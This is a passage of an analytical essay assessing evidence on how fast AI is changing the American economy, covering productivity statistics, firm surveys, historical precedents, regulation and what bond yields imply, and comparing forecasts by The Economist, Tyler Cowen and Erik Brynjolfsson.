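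This arithmetic also bears on Williams's flat "no" in March 2025. On a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast a month earlier, David Deming, a Harvard economist who helps run the survey of workers, had discussed evidence that generative AI had already raised American productivity. With generative AI used for 4.1% of work hours and the same range of gains, the total effect by then would have been about 0.6-1.2%, spread over two years. That would have been too small to distinguish from normal variation in official statistics. Williams was right that nobody could see an effect in the aggregate figures, but he couldn't have known that there was no effect.

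### Gains that get lost inside firms

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week.

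The surveyed executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year. That is close to the top of the newspaper's range and far below anything Amodei expects. The executives also report almost no gain so far, and Williams complained about this habit of promising gains in the future. Their answers about the past are better evidence, though an executive could easily overlook a gain of 1%.

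AI has advanced furthest in software, but even there it has increased coding much more than the software that reaches customers. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article by MIT Sloan. Downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and persuade people to use the result. This supports Williams's emphasis on organisations over technology. A 30% increase in releases is still large by the standards of almost any other industry, if the extra software is worth having.

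### The acceleration since 2022

American productivity has grown by about 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% between 2013 and 2019. The sequence of events does not support crediting AI for the increase. Productivity grew fastest in 2024, when only about 6% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI in production. Since then, productivity growth has slowed while adoption has climbed.

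Philip Luck, who directs the economics programme at CSIS, a Washington think-tank, offers a different explanation in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound. As they later let staff numbers fall gradually, output per hour rose without any new technology. Output has been growing at about its old pace, while growth in hours has slowed. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%.

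Luck tested the two explanations across industries. Industries that had kept the most surplus labour through 2021 later had the sharpest slowdown in hours. None of the six measures of AI exposure he tried, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries cut back on hours or had faster productivity growth. These results are good evidence against AI as the cause of the early acceleration. They are much less informative about the past two years, because the detailed industry figures for productivity stop in 2024, and effects inside individual firms could be too small to show up in a whole industry.

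The February house article gives other possible explanations. Tighter immigration policy has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, and that raises the average. Spending on data centres has lifted GDP directly. AI is in a sense responsible for that spending, but building data centres doesn't itself make workers in other jobs, such as accountants, more productive.

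Brynjolfsson replies that a major technology should produce slow gains at first. Firms have to redesign their processes, retrain staff and develop new products. Statisticians count the hours spent on this as work but record little of what it creates as output, so measured productivity dips before it climbs. He calls the pattern a J-curve, and argues that America is now moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was unconvinced, writing that "maybe there is a J-curve effect for AI" and "maybe not".

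Williams and Ramani could accept most of this, since their 2023 article also said that the big benefits would come only after firms reorganised. They differ from Brynjolfsson over timing. The J-curve's weakness is that people can use it to explain away any number of disappointing years, but Brynjolfsson deserves credit for saying when the benefits began to appear. So far the figures don't fit his account well. There was no obvious dip in 2023 or 2024, although the shedding of surplus workers could have hidden one, and growth should have picked up after 2025. His best evidence is the third quarter of 2026, when productivity rose at an annualised rate of 3.6%, but quarterly figures are volatile and the Bureau is due to revise this one on 8 December.

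## Arguments from history, regulation and financial markets

Statistics on jobs and productivity describe only the past. The Economist also used the history of earlier technologies, regulation, and share and bond prices to argue that AI would keep changing the economy slowly. It made most of these arguments in the house article of May 2023 and the linked article of May 2026. Williams has spoken under his own name about regulation and, briefly, about technology shares.

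### Railways and telephone exchanges

In May 2023 The Economist compared generative AI to America's railways, which many people believed had turned a farming country into an industrial power. Robert Fogel, an economic historian who won a Nobel prize partly for his work on those railways, estimated how rich America would have been if canals and other older transport had carried the freight instead. He found that the country would have reached its actual income per person of 1 January 1890 three months later, by 31 March. The newspaper thought a future Nobel prizewinner might well come to a similar conclusion about generative AI.

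Fogel found that railways added little to income because canals were already nearly as good. For much of the work that AI can do, the existing alternative is a human employee. A country that had to rely on its accountants instead of AI might lose little income, so the comparison could hold for national income. But Fogel measured income and not jobs, so his result is not evidence that the accountants would keep their jobs.

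Telephone operators are a better precedent for jobs. Automatic switching dates from 1892, but the Bell System installed its first fully automated office only in 1921. The number of American operators kept growing until it peaked at about 350,000 in the middle of the century, and most of the jobs lasted until the 1980s. The case shows that an occupation can grow for decades after a machine can do the work, if demand for the service rises fast enough. But telephone companies had to install machinery in every exchange, and a chatbot needs no comparable installation. The newspaper accepted that AI would take less than 90 years to sweep the labour market but did not say how much less, so its prediction rules out very little.

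### Growth since 1300

The Economist's linked article of May 2026 cites a 2012 paper by Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. Gordon found that since 1300 income per person in the most advanced economy of the day had never grown faster than about 2.5% a year. Other countries sometimes grew faster, but only by catching up with the leader. The Economist inferred that new technology has never destroyed jobs quickly either.

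The article's own evidence weakens that inference. In the middle of the 20th century American income per person grew by 2.5% a year, the fastest ever for a leading economy, and at times workers changed industries or occupations more than twice as fast as they do today. Evidently, a lot of disruption can happen even if growth has a ceiling. The article's better point about this period is that many people remember it for rising wages and widening opportunity.

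Silicon Valley's pessimists prefer to cite "Engels' pause", the period from 1790 to 1840 when British wages barely rose after inflation while factory owners made large profits. It is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the slums of Manchester in the 1840s. The Economist disputes that machines caused this. Steam power spread so slowly that in 1830 Britain used only about 160,000 horsepower, as much as 1,000 modern cars. Productivity therefore grew slowly, and so did wages, though no more slowly than in the half-century before. The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5m in 1760 to 12m in 1860. War and high tariffs on imported grain raised food prices, which caused much of the harm to living standards.

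This account depends partly on how one adjusts wages for inflation. Wages grew faster relative to the prices of what British producers sold than relative to the cost of living. The first comparison is the right one for judging whether employers kept an unfair share, and it suggests that on average they didn't. The second is a better guide to what workers could buy. Living costs could hold back workers' gains again. The newspaper's leader that week, *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), warned that AI firms could bid up the price of land and energy. It cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' share of America's peak electricity demand would rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 8.5% in 2027.

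### Regulation and the dispute with Tyler Cowen

The 2023 article took its argument about regulation from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In sectors with heavy state involvement, such as education and health care, competition is weak and unions resist job losses, so technology has little effect. Drivers on London's publicly run Underground earned almost twice the national median, although the technology to replace at least part of their work had existed for decades. When Edward Felten of Princeton and colleagues ranked occupations by exposure to AI, 14 of the top 20 were teaching jobs, and few governments would dare to replace teachers.

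AI also cannot reform planning rules, which the article described as the biggest obstacle to productivity in rich countries. It might even make them more of a burden, since an objector could use GPT-4 to produce a 1,000-page complaint in five minutes. These obstacles protect teachers and train drivers much better than copywriters or call-centre staff, whose employers don't need permission to replace them.

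Williams made a broader version of the argument in the March 2025 interview, Manifold's *Economics, AI, and Technological Progress*. Hsu told him that the economist Tyler Cowen, who had long complained of stagnation, now expected AI to bring very fast progress. Williams replied that Cowen was "way too bullish". He said that progress outside computing had clearly slowed, that average travel speeds in Britain had stopped rising and begun to fall, and that nobody today would build the Empire State Building in a year. He called the idea that AI alone would reverse this "just completely wrong". Hsu objected that some limits are physical, since fuel use climbs steeply at supersonic speeds. Williams agreed, but thought that regulation mattered as much as technology.

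Cowen's own writing is much closer to Williams's position than Hsu's summary of Cowen is. A month before the interview, Cowen argued in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that better AI makes every other bottleneck matter more. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number that reach patients will depend on how fast the regulator approves them. He also argued that slow sectors, many of them run or subsidised by government, tend to grow as a share of the economy, and that where people and AI work together, the people soon become the weakest performers and limit the combined result.

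*Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* excerpts an essay in which the economist recalls watching a video clip over a modem as a teenager. It played at about one frame a second, and he decided that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he would have been right to say that online video would never add much to economic growth.

Cowen guessed that AI would raise growth by half a percentage point a year. In 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*, he had estimated a quarter to half a point, and noted that Britain grew by only about 0.6% a year between 1760 and 1780, when the Industrial Revolution supposedly took off. His estimate had hardly changed by June 2026. According to the description of a talk in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising growth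 from about 2% to about 2.5%.

The Economist also arrived at a quarter to half a point when it calculated AI's possible contribution to productivity in February 2026, though it thought that figure too generous. Cowen's forecast would take America roughly up to Gordon's ceiling. He is an optimist because of the weight he puts on compounding. Starting from $80,000, income per person would reach about $215,000 after 50 years of 2% growth, and about $275,000 at 2.5%. Williams gave no number of his own, so it is hard to say how far apart he and Cowen are.

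### What investors expected

The 2023 article also cited financial markets as evidence. Shares in companies involved in AI had done worse than the global average over the previous year, and long-term interest rates had fallen since the excitement about AI began. Both trends have since reversed. Around the end of November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 stood at 26,721, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026). That was about double its level when the article came out, while the broader S&P 500 had risen by about three-quarters.

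Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published the argument about interest rates in January 2023. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The standard formula is r = ρ + σg, where r is the real rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (partly because they might die), g is expected growth, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and "explosive" growth of 30% implies 31%. A high risk of human extinction would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. At the end of 2022 the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors thought neither explosive growth nor extinction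 was likely for decades.

By 3 December 2026 the 30-year real rate had doubled to 3.31%, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. It remains far below anything that would signal explosive growth. If expected growth were the only cause, the formula would equate the 1.7-point rise with growth 1.7 points a year faster, but there are other causes. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, argues that saving and investment figures point overwhelmingly to the government's budget deficit. Strategists at ING, a Dutch bank, attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They think expectations of higher productivity explain 70% of that fifth, or 14% of the whole rise. If the same proportion held for the real rate since 2022, which is a big assumption,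 investors would have raised their forecasts of annual growth by about a quarter of a point, which is at the bottom of Cowen's range.

Even this may read too much into bond prices. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied American bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had taken the releases as a sign of faster growth. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Investors may have come to expect slower growth in consumption, a lower risk of catastrophe, or gains going to wealthy people, who save a lot and buy safe bonds. The results suggest that investors take AI seriously, but they don't suggest that the level of interest rates can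 be used to infer a growth forecast.

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to Chow and colleagues, argues that an investor who expects AI to bring either extinction or vast wealth has little reason to bet on it, because the money would be worthless to him by the time the bet paid off. Low rates in 2023 were therefore weaker evidence for the sceptics than the newspaper suggested, and higher rates now are weak evidence against them.

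Goldman Sachs estimated that in the best case generative AI would add about $430bn a year to worldwide sales of business software, with 1.1bn office workers paying around $400 each. The Economist calculated that even if American companies kept all of it as profit, pre-tax profits would rise only from 12% of GDP to 14%, a level they had reached in 2021. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic alone was heading for annualised revenue of $50bn, according to the leader, or about 12% of Goldman's best case. That doesn't refute the calculation, which assumed the full $430bn. But the article left out how much AI companies would spend before they earned that revenue.

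Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220bn of bonds that year by mid-August, double the total for all of 2025. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, Bivens rejects the popular idea that only AI spending saved America from a recession in early 2025, but agrees that the spending is strong. Williams told Hsu that he went "back and forth" on technology companies' valuations, and mentioned the reassuring argument that their investment was in line with their cash flow, unlike in the late 1990s. That argument is harder to make now that they borrow so heavily.

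The prediction that no single company would dominate has held up well. Andrews and Farboodi chose to study Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because they appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models, and no company has pulled clear of the rest since. The article also predicted that customers would switch easily, and Hsu told Williams that his company could easily replace OpenAI's models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. One reason the article gave, quoted from a leaked document reportedly from Google, was that one person with a good laptop could now do experiments that once took a large research organisation. That reason has held up less well, because today's leading companies need far more computing power than a laptop provides.

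Share prices and interest rates reflect what investors expect, and neither shows that AI has made the economy more productive. A crash wouldn't prove the sceptics right either. In August 2026, after an AI-focused hedge fund had lost $35bn in two weeks, Cowen wrote that Amazon and Google kept growing after the dotcom bubble burst.

### The warning signs

The linked article listed the signs that would show its view was failing: income per person in America growing faster than 2.5% a year while profits jumped and real wages stayed weak, and many industries losing a lot of jobs.

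The American economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. That doesn't show that growth has passed the first threshold, because the figure is a single quarter's pace extended over a year and isn't per person. Over the whole of 2025 the economy grew by 2.2%, according to The Economist, and by less per person because the population grew too. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.1% while a smaller share of adults worked or looked for work, so output per person probably grew by about 2% or less. Gordon's ceiling is also a long-run average. American income per person has often grown faster than 2.5% in a single year, as it did in the rebound of 2021, so only several such years in a row would be much evidence against it.

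The sign about profits and pay is the closest to appearing. Workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The International Business Times reported in December, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Robertson also describes "blockbuster" company earnings. But a fall in the labour share from 50% to 49.6% makes total pay less than 1% lower than it would otherwise have been. With output per hour up by 2.1%, hourly pay could still have risen by more than 1% relative to the prices firms charge. It may have done worse relative to the cost of living, as in Engels' day. The labour share has also been falling gradually since about 2000, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

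Heavy job losses across many industries have not happened. Unemployment is 4%. Jobs fell slightly in November because the public sector cut 12,000 while private employers added 6,000, according to RYT9, a Thai news site. The closest thing to such losses is in the white-collar industries that Burning Glass tracks, where the decline has been slow and limited to a few sectors.

According to the article, any disruption should show up in a recession, when weak firms fail and the others must change to survive. It notes that almost all of the routine jobs America has lost disappeared in past downturns. This last claim about AI can't be tested yet, because America is not in a recession. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reports that in early December markets had fully priced in a Federal Reserve interest-rate rise on the 9th, and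 central banks rarely raise rates in a slump. This creates a problem for the sceptics, because if AI will mainly destroy jobs in the next recession, the record employment before it, which the article also cites, is not very reassuring.

### A technology without a precedent

Steam engines, tractors and automatic switchboards each took over one kind of work and left people to do the rest. A technology that could do most mental work might leave people much less to do, and none of these historical cases is a precedent for that. The leader says people could eventually become uneconomical, as horses did after the car. The linked article concedes that advances in AI "could render current data, and extrapolations from this, obsolete", and that something can happen even if it never has before.

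The economist Charles Jones offers a partial answer in a 2026 paper, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers changed the long-run rate. Jones explains this by weak links, meaning that the speed of any complicated process is limited by the part that is hardest to improve. In one illustrative calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%.

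That number depends heavily on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. In the usual formula for combining inputs, an unlimited supply of half of them raises output by 19% if the elasticity is 0.2, but doubles it if the elasticity is 0.5. The calculation also covers only output, and with the lower elasticity GDP rises modestly even though AI does all the mental work that people now do for a living. A gain of 19% over 20 years would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, taking it only a little above Gordon's ceiling. So growth could stay fairly slow while office jobs disappeared, and the linked article is wrong to treat slow growth as protection against those job losses. Weak links would protect workers only if those who lost office jobs could move into the work that AI can't do.

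The leader starts from much the same evidence, accepting that AI has not yet destroyed many jobs and that technology has never reduced the overall demand for human labour in modern history. But it argues that AI is improving so fast that governments should build a safety net now, because conclusive evidence would come too late. It favours taxes on land, natural resources and unusually high profits, along with insurance against lost wages and Danish-style help with retraining and finding work. It also suggests that America may want some public ownership of AI firms, though it opposes slowing the technology down.

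It also points out that a political backlash doesn't require mass unemployment. Chinese competition cost perhaps 2m American jobs between 1999 and 2011, no more than employers lay off in a typical month, yet it helped bring Donald Trump to power. Both articles can be right, since it makes sense to insure against something unlikely. But they differ on when to act, as the linked article predicts that everyone will remain "none the wiser" until the next recession, while the leader calls for the safety-net to be in place before then.
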